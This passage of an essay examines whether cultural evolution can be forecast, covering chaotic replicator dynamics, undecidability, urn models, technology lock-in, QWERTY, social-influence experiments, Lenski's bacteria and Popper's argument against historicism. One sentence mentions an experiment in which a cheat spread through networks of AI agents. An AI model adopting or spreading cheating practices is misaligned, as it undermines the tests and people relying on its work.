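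Copying errors can cause chaos even where selection alone would not. *Chaos and language*, by Mitchener and Nowak, models a population in which people benefit from speaking the same grammar as those around them, and children sometimes learn a different grammar from their parents'. With perfect learning, the whole population would end up speaking one grammar. With three grammars and 79% accuracy, errors shift speakers from the first grammar to the second, from the second to the third and from the third back to the first, so the population cycles. With five grammars, lowering the accuracy with which children learn two of them from 75% to 73.5% turns a regular cycle into apparent chaos. Mitchener and Nowak chose the pattern of errors carefully to get this result, so it is weak evidence of how often real languages behave this way. But the model is a cultural one, and a difference of 1.5 percentage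 points in accuracy would be easy to miss.

Chaos no longer requires four types when copying happens in rounds. Falniowski and Mertikopoulos, in *On the Discrete-Time Origins of the Replicator Dynamics*, compare three rules for choosing between two options that each become less attractive as more people choose them, like two roads to the same town. All three rules turn into the same replicator equation when the rounds are very short. Under the first rule, which is the round-by-round equation behind the worked examples, the shares always converge. Under the second, each person looks at someone else at random and may imitate that person if they are doing better. Under the third, people weight the options exponentially by past payoffs. The second and third rules can become chaotic when the steps are large, because too many people switch at once and overshoot. A forecaster therefore has to know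 how people copy and how much they change at a time, as well as which option has the higher payoff.

### More traits, more chaos

These examples show that chaos can happen, but not how often it does. Ispolatov and Doebeli (2013), in *Chaos and Unpredictability in Evolution*, approached that question by generating evolving systems at random. They modelled a population of competing organisms with d traits, in which mutants replace residents whenever they can grow while rare. The population's traits then follow the equation

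dxᵢ/dt = Σbᵢⱼxⱼ + Σaᵢⱼₖxⱼxₖ − xᵢ³

The two sums describe how the traits jointly affect competition, and the last term pulls extreme values back. For each number of traits, Ispolatov and Doebeli drew 50 sets of coefficients at random, ran the equation from several starting points and measured λ. Chaos became noticeable at about 15 traits and was the most common outcome from about 35 upward. Above 75 traits, almost every system was chaotic.

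A path can settle only at a resting point that is stable in every direction, and each extra trait adds a direction in which the point might be unstable. But if each trait affects success separately, the system always settles, no matter how many traits there are.

A religion or a technology surely has more than 75 traits, but the relevant number is how many of them interact, which nobody has counted. Ispolatov and Doebeli's equation approximates any competition model of this kind, and they infer that any particular realistic model with many traits is likely to be chaotic too. That inference is too strong, because realistic models need not resemble random ones. For instance, if most of a technology's traits mattered independently of the rest, it might behave like a system with far fewer traits.

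Doebeli and Ispolatov later found that chaos can subside. *Diversity and coevolutionary dynamics in high-dimensional phenotype spaces* (2017) models populations that split into several lineages that evolve together. With two, three and four traits, a single lineage settled in about 85%, 81% and 74% of random cases respectively. Complicated motion was common at intermediate numbers of lineages, but it tended to stop as the community filled up and each lineage had less room to move. Even so, a quiet period is weak evidence that the system will stay quiet. Doebeli and Ispolatov suggest that a new kind of trait could start the motion again, and they interpret the evolution of flight in birds this way.

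### The forecast horizon

To measure λ, Ispolatov and Doebeli nudged a simulated path slightly, followed the original and the nudged path for a short time τ, and calculated

λ = (1/τ) ln(final gap ÷ initial gap)

They repeated this along the path and took the average. Solving the same formula for time gives the forecast horizon, the time after which the error exceeds what the forecaster can tolerate:

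T = (1/λ) ln(tolerated error ÷ initial error)

Suppose that λ is 0.1 per round and the forecaster can tolerate an error of 0.1, or ten percentage points of share. If the initial error is 0.001, the horizon is 10 × ln 100, or about 46 rounds. Measuring the start a thousand times more precisely cuts the initial error to 0.000001 and extends the horizon to 10 × ln 100,000, or about 115 rounds. Each further thousandfold improvement adds only another 69 rounds.

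| Initial error | Horizon if λ = 0.05 | If λ = 0.1 | If λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 46 rounds | 23 rounds | 12 rounds |
| 0.001 | 92 rounds | 46 rounds | 23 rounds |
| 0.000001 | 230 rounds | 115 rounds | 58 rounds |

The formula assumes that the model is perfect. If the model gets each round's change wrong by 0.001, always in the direction that errors grow, the forecast fails after about 24 rounds even with a perfect measurement of the start. The exponent is an average, so errors grow faster along some parts of a path than others. They also stop growing once they are as large as the range of possible outcomes.

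A chaotic system can still have a forecast horizon long enough to be useful. If each round is a 25-year generation, a horizon of 46 rounds is 1,150 years. Some features of a system also stay predictable for longer than others. In a simulation with 150 traits, Ispolatov and Doebeli plotted two traits along paths that started 0.001 apart, and the paths looked identical for a long time before they visibly separated. The errors grew fast in only a few of the 150 directions, and those directions barely affected the two plotted traits.

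### Games that can imitate almost anything

Andrade, Frongillo and Piliouras (2021), in *Learning in Matrix Games can be Arbitrarily Complex*, proved that the replicator equation hardly restricts behaviour, which leaves little basis for a general theory of where selection leads. They studied matrix games, in which a table lists the payoff to each type from meeting each other type, and a type's fitness is its average payoff. For any smooth system of equations whose state stays in a suitable bounded region, any level of precision and any length of time, there is a matrix game in which the replicator equation reproduces that system's behaviour to that precision for that long.

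The proof replaces the original equations with close polynomial approximations. It then treats each distinct product of variables as a new variable, which turns the equations into a standard ecological model of interacting species. Finally, it converts the species' numbers into shares and adds one more type so that the shares sum to one.

The method needs no approximation for the Lorenz system, three equations that the meteorologist Edward Lorenz published in 1963 and that became the standard example of the "butterfly effect". The resulting game has 11 types, two of which are there only for bookkeeping. The replicator equation moves the types' shares along an exact but distorted copy of Lorenz's chaotic path.

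A forecaster who knows only that memes undergo selection can infer almost nothing about how they will evolve, because the payoffs determine that. An argument that history must converge on some outcome because it is an evolutionary process therefore needs a further premise about who gains what from whom.

### Turning a population into a computer

Undecidability comes from a more elaborate version of the same construction. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer, with a long tape of symbols and a fixed table of instructions. At each step it reads one symbol and, depending on its current state, writes a symbol, moves at most one place along the tape and enters a new state. It stops if it reaches a halting state. Given enough tape and time, a Turing machine can run any program that a laptop can.

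If a general procedure could determine which programs eventually stop, a programmer could write a program that applied the procedure to its own code and did the opposite of the answer. The program would run for ever if the answer was "stops" and stop if the answer was "runs for ever", so either answer would be wrong.

To extend this result to populations, Andrade and colleagues began in 2022 with a set of polynomial equations that other mathematicians had built to simulate a universal Turing machine, which can run any program. The equations move a point around a 17-dimensional sphere. The point's starting position encodes the program's input, much as a long decimal can encode a text, and the point enters a particular region if and only if the program stops with a particular output. Andrade and colleagues adjusted the equations to keep every variable positive, then converted them into a matrix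 game with their earlier method. In the game, a set of starting shares represents a program and its input, and a region of possible shares represents an output. Whether the population ever enters such a region is therefore undecidable in general.

They prove that a game of this kind exists with at most about 1.25 × 10¹⁷ (125 quadrillion) types, but they expect that a much smaller game would be enough.

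### What undecidability leaves open

The theorem does not imply that a particular cultural contest is undecidable, and Andrade and colleagues say that undecidability may not hold for specific games. Similarly, we can tell that a program that prints one line and exits will stop.

The result also depends on shares having unlimited precision. But in a population of a million people, a share can change only in steps of one millionth. If the number of types is also fixed, this is a closed model of the kind Day described, and the question has a computable answer.

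Noise has a similar effect. Braverman, Grigo and Rojas (2012), in *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics*, showed that even a little noise stops a system from acting as a universal computer and makes its long-run statistics computable. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) extends part of this result to any amount of noise in a broad class of bounded systems. Real copying is always noisy, so undecidability is probably irrelevant to forecasts about culture. Chaos is the more serious problem, because noise makes the individual path harder to predict.

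Many games also converge. In potential games, everyone's incentives align with a single quantity, which selection increases until it can rise no further. *Disc Game Dynamics* (2025) adds that, for a wide class of games, a simple test of whether rare types can invade is enough to guarantee convergence, though convergence may be too slow to matter in practice.

Evidence is mixed on how often learning converges. No learning rule leads every game to a Nash equilibrium, a state in which nobody gains by switching. According to *Swim till You Sink* (2024), this is true whatever information or computing power the rule uses. But *On the Complexity of Learning Nash Equilibria* (2026) says the impossibility arises in some degenerate games, roughly those with coincidental ties, and almost all games are non-degenerate. However, Andrade and colleagues cite simulations in which complicated games are typically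 chaotic. A forecaster can't assume convergence or chaos without looking at the game.

### Averages and bounds

Climate forecasts concern averages and ranges, which can be predictable even when day-to-day weather is not. Weather is chaotic, so no one can say today whether it will rain in Paris on a given day next June, but June will almost certainly be warmer than January.

The replicator equation has an exact counterpart, which *Time averages, recurrence and transience in the stochastic replicator dynamics* (2009) gives as a theorem. If every type's share eventually stays above some fixed minimum, the average shares over time converge to a single mix in which all types are equally fit. In continuous time, the logarithm of a type's share grows at a rate equal to its fitness minus the mean fitness. If the share stays away from zero, its logarithm stays bounded, so over a long period the growth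 rate must average zero. Every type therefore has the same average fitness. Since fitness in a matrix game is a weighted sum of the shares, the forecaster can find the average shares by solving a set of linear equations.

In the chaotic game that Skyrms studied, the solution gives the four types shares of about 12.6%, 86.6%, 0.7% and 0.1%. These are the long-run averages as long as no type's share keeps sinking towards zero, so a forecaster can state them without simulating the chaos. Ispolatov and Doebeli found a looser regularity in their random systems with 100 or more traits. The values that a trait took over a long period had the same three-peaked distribution whatever the coefficients.

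Forecasting long-run averages can fail too. In the four-type games of *On Coexistence of Conservative Replicator Dynamics with Four Strategies* (2026), a whole line of mixes can be in balance, and different loops have averages at different points on that line. Sometimes there is no long-run average, which *Stable and Historic Behavior in Replicator Equations Generated by Similar-Order Preserving Mappings* (2022) calls historic behaviour. Suppose that three memes take turns dominating, and each turn is twice as long as the one before. By the end of each turn, that turn makes up more than half of the record, so the average never settles.

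A more basic limitation is that the theorem can't help predict whether a takeover will happen. It assumes that no type's share dwindles to nothing, but in a takeover one kind of replicator nearly disappears.

Bounds are more useful here. Suppose machine-stored memes leave on average at least 1.05 copies for every copy that brain-stored memes leave, whatever the mix of memes. The ratio of the two groups' shares then grows by at least 5% per round, even if the shares within each group are chaotic. The 94 rounds of the first worked example are therefore an upper limit on the time machine-stored memes need to go from 1% to half. But the forecaster has to show that the advantage holds in every mix the population might pass through, which is much harder than measuring it today.

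When no such advantage exists, it may still be possible to identify a set of states that the process can enter but not leave. *Swim till You Sink* discusses using such sets, called sink equilibria, as predictions. They can be extremely hard to find in large games.

### Finding out which case applies

A forecaster can first compare how fast a meme spreads where it is rare and where it is common. If its advantage over its rivals is the same in otherwise similar communities, fitness probably does not depend on shares, and the chaos described here cannot arise. If the advantage differs, the forecaster can then examine who affects whom. *Poincaré-Bendixson Limit Sets in Multi-Agent Learning* (2021) contrasts games in which influence runs in a ring with a game in which any player can affect any other. The latter game becomes chaotic with only three players and two options each.

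The forecaster can then fit a model, run it from pairs of slightly different starting points and measure λ from how fast the gap between each pair grows. The interval between measurements must be long enough for the initial difference to line up with the direction in which errors grow fastest, but short enough that the gap has not stopped growing at the limits of the system. One pair of runs is not enough, because Sato and colleagues found regular and chaotic paths side by side. The forecaster should also repeat the test across all the payoffs that the data allow. In the game that Skyrms studied, a range from 2.4 to 5 would include an equilibrium, several cycles and chaos.

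Long-run behaviour may also be the wrong thing to look at, because a forecast for 2100 depends on how fast errors grow between now and 2100, which may differ from the long-run average. As Skyrms put it, an attractor "lives at t = infinity, but we do not". With the payoff at 4, the shares eventually follow a regular loop, but they look chaotic for more than 50 units of time first.

If the resulting horizon lies beyond the target date, chaos is no reason to give up on the forecast. If the horizon falls before that date, the forecaster can only offer averages or bounds, and has to check separately that the conditions for those hold.

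These tests examine the model rather than the culture. Detecting chaos directly from records is much harder. Sato and colleagues estimate that extrapolating the behaviour of a system with more than about five dimensions takes an enormous amount of data, and cultural history supplies only one run, with patchy records. It is therefore hard to show whether a given culture is chaotic, which is a problem both for forecasters who want to rule chaos out and for critics who cite it as proof that cultural forecasting is hopeless.

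## Testing whether early chance picks the winner

The tests for chaos assumed that shares follow a fixed rule and that chance plays no part. Chance always affects real populations. Its effects often average out, but not when being ahead attracts more copying, because a lead gained by luck then reinforces itself. David (1985), in *Clio and the Economics of QWERTY*, calls a sequence of changes path-dependent if much earlier events, including largely accidental ones, can have an important influence on the eventual outcome. In such a sequence, a forecaster at the start may be unable to name the winner even with a perfect model.

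### The Pólya urn

The simplest example is an urn model named after the mathematician George Pólya. The urn starts with one red ball and one black ball. Each step consists of drawing a ball at random and returning it with another of the same colour. The colours stand for two equally fit memes, and each draw for one act of copying.

The first draw is red with probability 1/2. If it is red, the urn then holds two reds and one black, so the second draw is red with probability 2/3. After two reds, the third is red with probability 3/4. The chance of three reds in a row is therefore 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 = 1/4, which is twice the chance of three heads in a row. Two reds followed by a black have probability 1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4 = 1/12. The other two orders are equally likely, so the chance of exactly two reds is also 1/4.

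| Reds in three draws | Red share of the urn | Chance | Chance of as many heads with a fair coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20% | 25% | 12.5% |
| 1 | 40% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 60% | 25% | 37.5% |
| 3 | 80% | 25% | 12.5% |

The same pattern holds for any number of draws. Any particular sequence of n draws with k reds has probability k!(n − k)! ÷ (n + 1)!, and there are n! ÷ (k!(n − k)!) such sequences. Multiplying the two gives the probability of drawing k reds, which is 1/(n + 1) whatever k is. After 99 draws, each of the 100 possible counts of red has a 1% chance. The share of red settles down because each new ball matters less than the one before, and by the thousandth draw a ball moves it by less than a tenth of a percentage point. But the value it settles at is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1.

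Forecasts of a chaotic system get worse the further ahead they extend, but a forecaster who waits for some draws from the urn can predict even its final share quite well. Before the first draw, every final share is equally likely. If eight of the first ten draws are red, red has about a 97% chance of ending up in the majority. After 100 draws, the final share will usually be within ten percentage points of the current one. A forecaster therefore needs to know whether the early stage of a contest is already over.

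### How strong the feedback is

In Pólya's urn, a colour's chance of being copied equals its share. Suppose instead that the chance is proportional to the square of its number of balls. After a first red draw, the chance of another red is 4/5, rising to 9/10 and then 16/17 if red keeps being drawn. About 54% of the time, the first colour drawn takes every later draw. David cites a theorem by W. Brian Arthur and colleagues showing that, in a general class of urns with unbounded increasing returns, one colour's share is certain to approach 100%, but nobody can say in advance which colour.

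A difference in fitness changes the result, though sometimes very slowly. If each red ball in the original urn is 5% more likely to be drawn than each black one, red's share approaches 100% in the long run. But the ratio of red to black grows only as the number of black balls raised to the power 0.05, so doubling the ratio takes about a millionfold increase in black balls. Early luck would set the shares for as long as any forecaster is likely to care. Old balls never leave the urn, but in the replicator equation each round of copies replaces the previous one, so the same 5% advantage doubles the ratio in about 14 rounds. Early luck therefore matters most where copies last a long time.

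### Arthur's competing technologies

Many technologies improve as more people use them. Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, showed how small events can then lock an economy into one technology, and why knowing supply and demand is not enough to predict which one. He had described the mechanism in a working paper, *On Competing Technologies and Historical Small Events* (1983).

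Suppose two technologies, A and B, compete for buyers who arrive one at a time in random order and keep what they choose. Half of the buyers prefer A and half prefer B. Each buyer gets 20 units of benefit from the technology they prefer or 11 from the other, plus 2 units for every earlier buyer of the one they choose. At first, buyers follow their own taste. But once A is five buyers ahead, its extra 10 units outweigh the 9 units by which B's fans prefer B, and everyone buys A from then on. The same happens with B if it gets five ahead.

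Until that happens, A's lead is equally likely to go up or down by one with each buyer. On average, it takes 25 buyers for A to get five ahead or five behind. A's chance of winning is (lead + 5) ÷ 10, so it is 50% at the start and 80% once A is three ahead. If 60% of buyers prefer A, its starting chance is 88%, according to the formula for unequal groups in *Arthur's model of competing technologies with increasing returns*.

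The better technology can lose. If B's fans get 24 units from B instead of 20, one A fan and one B fan together get 35 units from B and 31 from A, before counting the benefit from earlier buyers. A now needs a lead of seven to convert B's fans, but it still wins 42% of the time.

Arthur defines "small events" as whatever lies outside the observer's knowledge, which here means the order in which buyers arrive. The chance in the model may therefore consist of hidden variables, but to measure them an observer would have to find out when each buyer's old machine will break down. Arthur concluded that there may be theoretical as well as practical limits to predicting the economic future. Even so, an observer can usefully forecast from the model that one technology will take the whole market, and can estimate each technology's odds of winning.

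The forecast changes if adoption makes a technology less attractive, as when hydroelectric dams use up the best sites. Latecomers then choose whichever option has fallen behind, and in Arthur's symmetrical model the market always approaches an even split. Both technologies can also survive if the gains from adoption run out early enough. The model leaves out pricing and strategy because nobody owns either technology. It also assumes that buyers do not look ahead. Arthur suspected that looking ahead would usually make lock-in worse, since people might adopt a standard only because they expected it to win.

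### Forty-eight songs in eight worlds

Testing a model like this takes more than one history. Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006) created several in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*. They recruited 14,341 participants, mostly through a website for teenagers, for two experiments with 48 songs by unknown bands. Participants picked songs from a list, listened to them, rated them from one to five stars and could then download them.

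Some participants saw only the names of the bands and songs. A larger group also saw download counts for each song. The researchers randomly divided this group into eight "worlds", each of which started with zero downloads, and showed participants how many earlier members of their own world had downloaded each song. In the first experiment, the songs appeared in a grid in random order. In the second, they appeared in a single column with the most downloaded at the top, which made popularity more noticeable.

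The researchers measured inequality with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 if every song has the same share of downloads and approaches 1 if one song has them all. In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the group that chose independently, and the ranked list increased the inequality further.

To measure unpredictability, they averaged the differences in each song's share of downloads between every pair of worlds. A song with 2%, 4% and 9% of downloads in three worlds would score about 4.7 percentage points. They then averaged over all the songs and compared the result with the differences between random halves of the independent group. Success was less predictable in the worlds with social influence, and least predictable with the ranked list.

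The experiment measured a song's quality by its market share in the independent group. Better songs did better on average, but a forecaster who knew each song's quality could have ruled out little more than the best songs doing very badly or the worst doing extremely well. Market share was hardest to predict for the best songs, and rank was hardest to predict for the middling ones. Every world had the same songs and listeners were assigned to worlds at random, so more research into the songs or the listeners could not have removed this uncertainty.

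Salganik and colleagues expected social influence to be far stronger in real markets, where advertising and critics add to it. Their participants could not talk to each other and could take part only once. But a strong effect of early luck in a short experiment might fade if the market ran longer.

### Parties that swapped sides

In *Opinion cascades and the unpredictability of partisan polarization*, Macy, Deri and colleagues (2019) applied the same method to political opinions. They asked Democrats and Republicans in the United States about 20 unfamiliar issues, such as robot lawyers and a ban on cryptocurrencies. Their first experiment divided 2,271 people among ten separate worlds. In eight of these, the colour of the text showed which party's members had been more likely to agree so far.

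Social influence more than doubled the average gap between the parties and made its direction arbitrary. On 13 of the 20 issues, the party that was more likely to agree in one world was less likely to agree in another. Between pairs of influence worlds, the party more in favour of an issue differed 49% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance.

As with the urn, the first few answers predicted the outcome far better than the issue's own appeal to each party did. The partisan gap among the first ten people to answer had a correlation of 0.67 with the gap among everyone who answered later in the same world. The gap in the worlds without influence, which reflects the issue's own appeal, had a correlation of only 0.18 with that later gap. Squaring these figures shows that the first ten answers accounted for about 45% of the variation and the issue's own appeal for about 3%.

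The results show that a sharp division of opinion is weak evidence that the division was inevitable. They do not imply that the parties could easily have swapped sides on every issue, because Macy and colleagues chose issues on which people had few settled views.

### When quality catches up

Arnout van de Rijt (2019), in *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, argues that popularity usually comes to reflect quality again. Even if many people choose what is popular, an inferior option's lead shrinks when enough others choose what is best, because the inferior option then attracts a smaller share of new choices than it already holds.

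Suppose an inferior option gets 800 of the first 1,000 choices by luck. After that, 45% of people pick the most popular option and 55% pick the best one. The inferior option gets only 45% of new choices, so it loses its lead after about 6,000 more. The people who pick the most popular option then switch, and everyone chooses the better one. But if 55% of people pick the most popular option, the inferior one keeps getting 55% of new choices and will almost certainly stay ahead.

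In the first case, an experimenter who stopped after 3,000 choices in total would still find the inferior option at 57% and might conclude that it had locked in. Van de Rijt therefore ran a new experiment with enough choices for each trial to converge, and reports that the superior option eventually won every time. In a 2008 follow-up to the music experiment, Salganik and Watts showed participants an upside-down popularity ranking. For most songs the false popularity became real, but the very best songs recovered in the long run.

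*The marginal majority effect* (2024) turns the idea into a test that a forecaster can apply. It compares how much a slight lead in popularity affects people's choices with how much the difference in quality does. In its data, which cover matters of both fact and taste, lock-in could occur when the lead had the larger effect, and popularity corrected itself when the lead had a smaller effect or none.

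Self-correction seems less likely for technologies that have to work together. Someone can ignore the charts and download a better song without losing anything, but a railway with a better track gauge than its neighbours' can't run its trains on their lines. *Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia entry, explains that a gauge becomes more valuable to a railway as more connecting lines use it. Anyone forecasting correction in such a market has to show that enough people would accept being incompatible.

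### The QWERTY dispute

The best-known historical case of alleged lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In David's account, Christopher Sholes rearranged an alphabetical keyboard to stop his machine's metal typebars from jamming, and Remington began making the machine in 1873. By 1880 there were probably no more than about 5,000 in the United States. Touch typing then spread in the late 1880s using Remington's layout. Typists learned the layout employers had, which led employers to buy more machines with that layout. Rival manufacturers adopted it too, because they could change their keys cheaply while typists could not easily relearn theirs.

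David concluded that the industry had standardised on "the wrong system". He cited US Navy experiments from the 1940s in which a keyboard layout patented by August Dvorak repaid the cost of retraining within ten days.

The economists Stan Liebowitz and Stephen Margolis attacked this account in *The Fable of the Keys* (1990) and *Typing Errors* (1996), an article for the magazine Reason. They tracked down the Navy report, which found that the 14 typists who retrained on Dvorak's layout gained 75% in speed, while the 18 who trained further on QWERTY gained 28%. But the report measured the two groups' progress differently, which favoured the Dvorak group. According to a later investigator, Earle Strong, Dvorak conducted the experiment himself and owned the patent on the layout.

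Strong ran a better-controlled test for the US government in the 1950s. Ten typists needed well over 25 days of training, at four hours a day, to type as fast on the new layout as they had on QWERTY. After that, they improved more slowly than ten matched typists who had stayed with QWERTY. Liebowitz and Margolis also found newspaper reports of many typing contests around 1888 in which fast typists used rival keyboards, so QWERTY won despite having competitors.

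This is good evidence that the market did not reject a vastly better keyboard, but much weaker evidence that QWERTY had to win. If several layouts were about equally good, early accidents could have decided between them even more easily, and the winner would have been just as hard to forecast. Kay (2011), in *Separating Myth from Probability in the Origins and Evolution of QWERTY*, adds that three studies cited by the critics found Dvorak's layout to be 2.3%, 5% and 6.2% faster. Kay argues that in an ordinary market even a margin of that size should be enough to displace a rival unless something is blocking the switch.

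Kay also found that QWERTY was nearly optimal for Sholes's machine, in which neighbouring typebars tended to jam. In the 145,000 words of Mark Twain's *Life on the Mississippi*, letters on neighbouring typebars follow each other 146 times with QWERTY and 2,358 times with Dvorak's layout. In 2011 Kay still agreed with David and Arthur, because the layout had outlived the problem it solved. But in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Galbraith and Kay (2025) argue that QWERTY resulted from deliberate design and a strategy for protecting intellectual property, and should no longer be the standard example of an accident of history.

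Good design and path dependence are compatible here. An engineer in 1873 who understood the typebars could have predicted which layouts would suit Sholes's machine. To predict today's computer keyboards, the engineer would also have had to know that typists would learn to touch-type on that machine and that their habits would outlast it.

Liebowitz and Margolis point out that nearly every country with a similar alphabet adopted QWERTY with minor changes, which would be strong evidence of its merit if those countries had chosen independently. But Galbraith and Kay mention a typewriter sold in France that had a QWERTY keyboard in 1901 and the French AZERTY layout by 1911. France seems more likely to have modified an imported layout than to have arrived at a similar one independently.

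### Twelve populations of bacteria

Biologists can rerun evolution under much tighter control. In 1988 Richard Lenski founded 12 populations of the bacterium *Escherichia coli* from a common ancestor and kept them apart in identical conditions. Every day the laboratory moves a hundredth of each population into fresh growth medium, where it grows for about 6.6 generations before the next transfer (Maddamsetti and Bower-Bir, 2018, *Parallels and promising directions*). After 30 years, the populations had gone through 70,000 generations. The laboratory also regularly freezes samples, which it can later revive.

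All 12 populations evolved to grow faster than their ancestor in the same medium. That medium also contains citrate, which *E. coli* normally cannot use as food when oxygen is present. For more than 30,000 generations, none of the populations could use it either, but one had evolved the ability by about generation 31,500.

Blount, Borland and Lenski (2008) tested whether this had required one extremely rare mutation, which could have happened at any time, or whether earlier mutations had prepared the way. They revived samples from different points in that population's history and let them evolve again. No citrate users appeared among 8.4 trillion cells of the ancestor, or among 9 trillion cells from samples of the first 15,000 generations. Later samples were significantly more likely to produce them. Some change by about generation 20,000 had apparently raised the odds, although the ability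 remained rare.

However, the chance that an outcome recurs depends on the environment as well as the organism. In 2016 Van Hofwegen and colleagues grew *E. coli* in conditions that favored citrate use much more strongly than Lenski's did. They obtained 46 independent citrate-using mutants, some within 12 generations. Citrate use, which looked like a historical accident in Lenski's populations, looked routine in these cultures. A forecast based on reruns therefore applies only to conditions like those of the reruns.

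### Convergence and simultaneous invention

Vertebrates and octopuses evolved camera-like eyes separately, and insects, pterosaurs, birds and bats each evolved powered flight. The laws of optics and aerodynamics limit which designs work, so lineages with very different histories can reach similar solutions. If culture faces similar limits, early accidents may affect only the details of the long-run outcome.

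In *Are Inventions Inevitable?* (1922), the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas listed 148 inventions and discoveries that two or more people had made independently. Newton and Leibniz both developed calculus, for example, and Darwin and Wallace both arrived at natural selection. If one member of either pair had died young, the other would still have made the discovery.

The list is persuasive about many individual inventors, but less so about history as a whole. Most of these people had read the same books and were working on the same problems, so their work reruns only the last few years before a discovery, not the centuries leading up to it. We also can't calculate from the list how often inventions recur, because it leaves out those that only one person made. Some of those might have recurred if publication hadn't made a second invention unnecessary.

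The Americas and Eurasia are a better comparison, since their peoples had almost no contact for more than 10,000 years. Farming, cities and writing arose in both. But ancient Mexicans, who put wheels on small figurines, do not seem to have built carts, and no society in the Americas smelted iron before Europeans arrived. A forecaster could have done reasonably well predicting agriculture but badly predicting a particular sequence of machines.

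Traits also recur more reliably than variants do. Arthur imagines an island where cars arrive all at once and drivers may use either side of the road. One can safely predict that they will all end up on the same side, but not which side. Real countries fit this pattern, since each has a rule and the rules differ.

### Rerunning the process

These cases suggest a way to test any claim that selection makes an outcome inevitable. Researchers can rerun the process, or find histories that ran separately, and count how often the outcome recurs. The forecaster should define the outcome before the count, because "a keyboard standard" will recur far more often than "QWERTY". The runs must also last long enough for any self-correction to occur. Restarting from later points, as Blount and colleagues did, can show roughly when an outcome became likely.

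Showing that an outcome is nearly inevitable takes many runs. An outcome with probability p in each independent run occurs in all n runs with probability pⁿ. If it occurs in eight runs out of eight, the forecaster can be fairly confident that p is at least about 69%, because any lower p would have made that result less than 5% likely. Two out of two supports a minimum of only 22%, and supporting a minimum of 95% takes 59 runs without an exception.

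Some kinds of culture are becoming easier to rerun. Vaid's 12 separate networks of AI agents are an example, although the experimenter planted the first cheat. Researchers could leave the start to chance in similar networks and measure how often the same practice wins.

Nobody can rerun the rise of machines as a whole. Many countries have industrialised, but they count as little more than one run in this test because they have bought, copied and stolen each other's machines from the beginning.

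## Allowing for inventions nobody can yet describe

Better measurement can expose a hidden variable, and reruns can show how much early chance matters, but neither gives information about a meme that does not exist yet. Karl Popper thought this gap alone made it impossible to forecast history. He wrote *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957) against historicism, his name for the view that social science should aim to predict history by discovering its laws or trends. In the preface he explained that his main arguments, worked out by 1935, showed only that historicism was a poor method, but that he now believed he could refute it.

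### Popper's argument

The refutation has five steps:

1. The growth of human knowledge strongly influences the course of history.
2. We cannot predict the future growth of scientific knowledge by rational or scientific methods.
3. We therefore cannot predict the future course of history.
4. So there can be no theoretical history that supports predictions in the way that theoretical physics does.
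5. The basic aim of historicism is therefore misconceived.

McDonough (2021), in *Popper's Argument against Spengler's "Historicism"*, illustrates the third step with Thomas Malthus, who predicted mass starvation from population growth and the resources known in his day. Malthus could not have known what people would later learn about producing food and limiting births.

Popper exempted conditional predictions, such as an economist's claim that certain changes will follow under certain conditions. He also accepted that astronomers can predict eclipses unconditionally. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* attributes this to his view that the solar system is isolated, stationary and repetitive, while modern society is none of these. He also thought historicists confuse trends with laws. A law holds everywhere, but a trend, such as Butler's progression from the lever to the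 steamship, can stop when the conditions behind it change.

### The case for the key premise

Most of the dispute is about step 2. Popper found it convincing in itself, and *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his reason, that "we cannot anticipate today what we shall know only tomorrow". A prediction detailed enough to identify a new idea already contains that idea, as the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre illustrates with a story in chapter 8 of *After Virtue* (1981). Someone in the Stone Age predicts that somebody will invent the wheel within ten years. A companion asks what a wheel is. The forecaster describes a rim, spokes and a hub, and then realises that nobody is going to invent the wheel, because the forecaster has just invented it by describing it.

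MacIntyre had made a similar case in 1972, and two philosophers replied to it that year. Morrison (1972), in *Do Social Events Defy Scientific Prediction?*, objected that MacIntyre's argument would rule out any social science. The wheel story doesn't have that consequence, and *After Virtue* mentions things that make people predictable, such as timetables and the tendency to catch more colds in winter. Taylor (1972), in *A Response to MacIntyre*, agreed with much of the paper but held that many events are unpredictable because people's interpretations of themselves play a part in them. If Taylor is right, the inventions that could upset a forecast include new religions and identities as well as new machines.

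In *The Open Universe* (1982), Popper also published what he claimed was a formal proof of step 2. He concluded that no scientific predictor, human or machine, can predict its own future results by scientific methods. The basic difficulty is that a machine that fully works out its next result has already produced it, so the answer comes too late to be a forecast. The same applies to a whole society if we treat all its scientists and computers as one large predictor.

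But one can often predict some features of a result with little work. Before multiplying 417 by 688, anyone can see that the product lies between 240,000 (400 × 600) and 350,000 (500 × 700) and ends in 6. Similarly, MacIntyre's forecaster could have made a prediction about future knowledge without inventing anything, by predicting that someone would soon find an easier way to move heavy loads.

### From influence to unpredictability

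The philosopher Peter Urbach published the article *Is Any of Popper's Arguments against Historicism Valid?* in 1978. One can doubt both step 2 and the inference from it to step 3.

In the Mises Wire article *Popper and the Course of History*, David Gordon attacks step 2. If "future knowledge" means what people will know later but do not know now, then by definition we have none of it now. Gordon compares this to a professor who tells a class that they will get some exam questions wrong because nobody can know the answers to questions they don't know the answers to. The professor's reason is trivially true, but it does not show that the exam contains any such questions. Popper's definition likewise does not show that the future contains any discoveries we cannot foresee.

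Gordon would still bet that it does, given how many past discoveries nobody anticipated. Step 2 seems best read in the same way, as an empirical generalisation. A great deal of evidence supports it, but that evidence can only show that it holds often or usually, not "for strictly logical reasons".

Step 3 has a different problem. Something can depend on unpredictable causes and still be predictable, as the seasons are despite chaotic weather. Popper allowed for this when he wrote that his argument rules out predicting history only to the extent that new knowledge may influence it. So the forecaster has to ask how much a new discovery could change the outcome in question.

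Suppose that machine-stored memes leave 5% more copies per round than brain-stored ones. If future inventions can move this advantage by at most three percentage points either way, the forecaster can still name the winner. If they can move it by six points, even the winner is uncertain. But a three-point limit is itself a claim about inventions that nobody has made yet, so the forecaster needs an independent reason to believe it, such as a physical limit on cost or speed.

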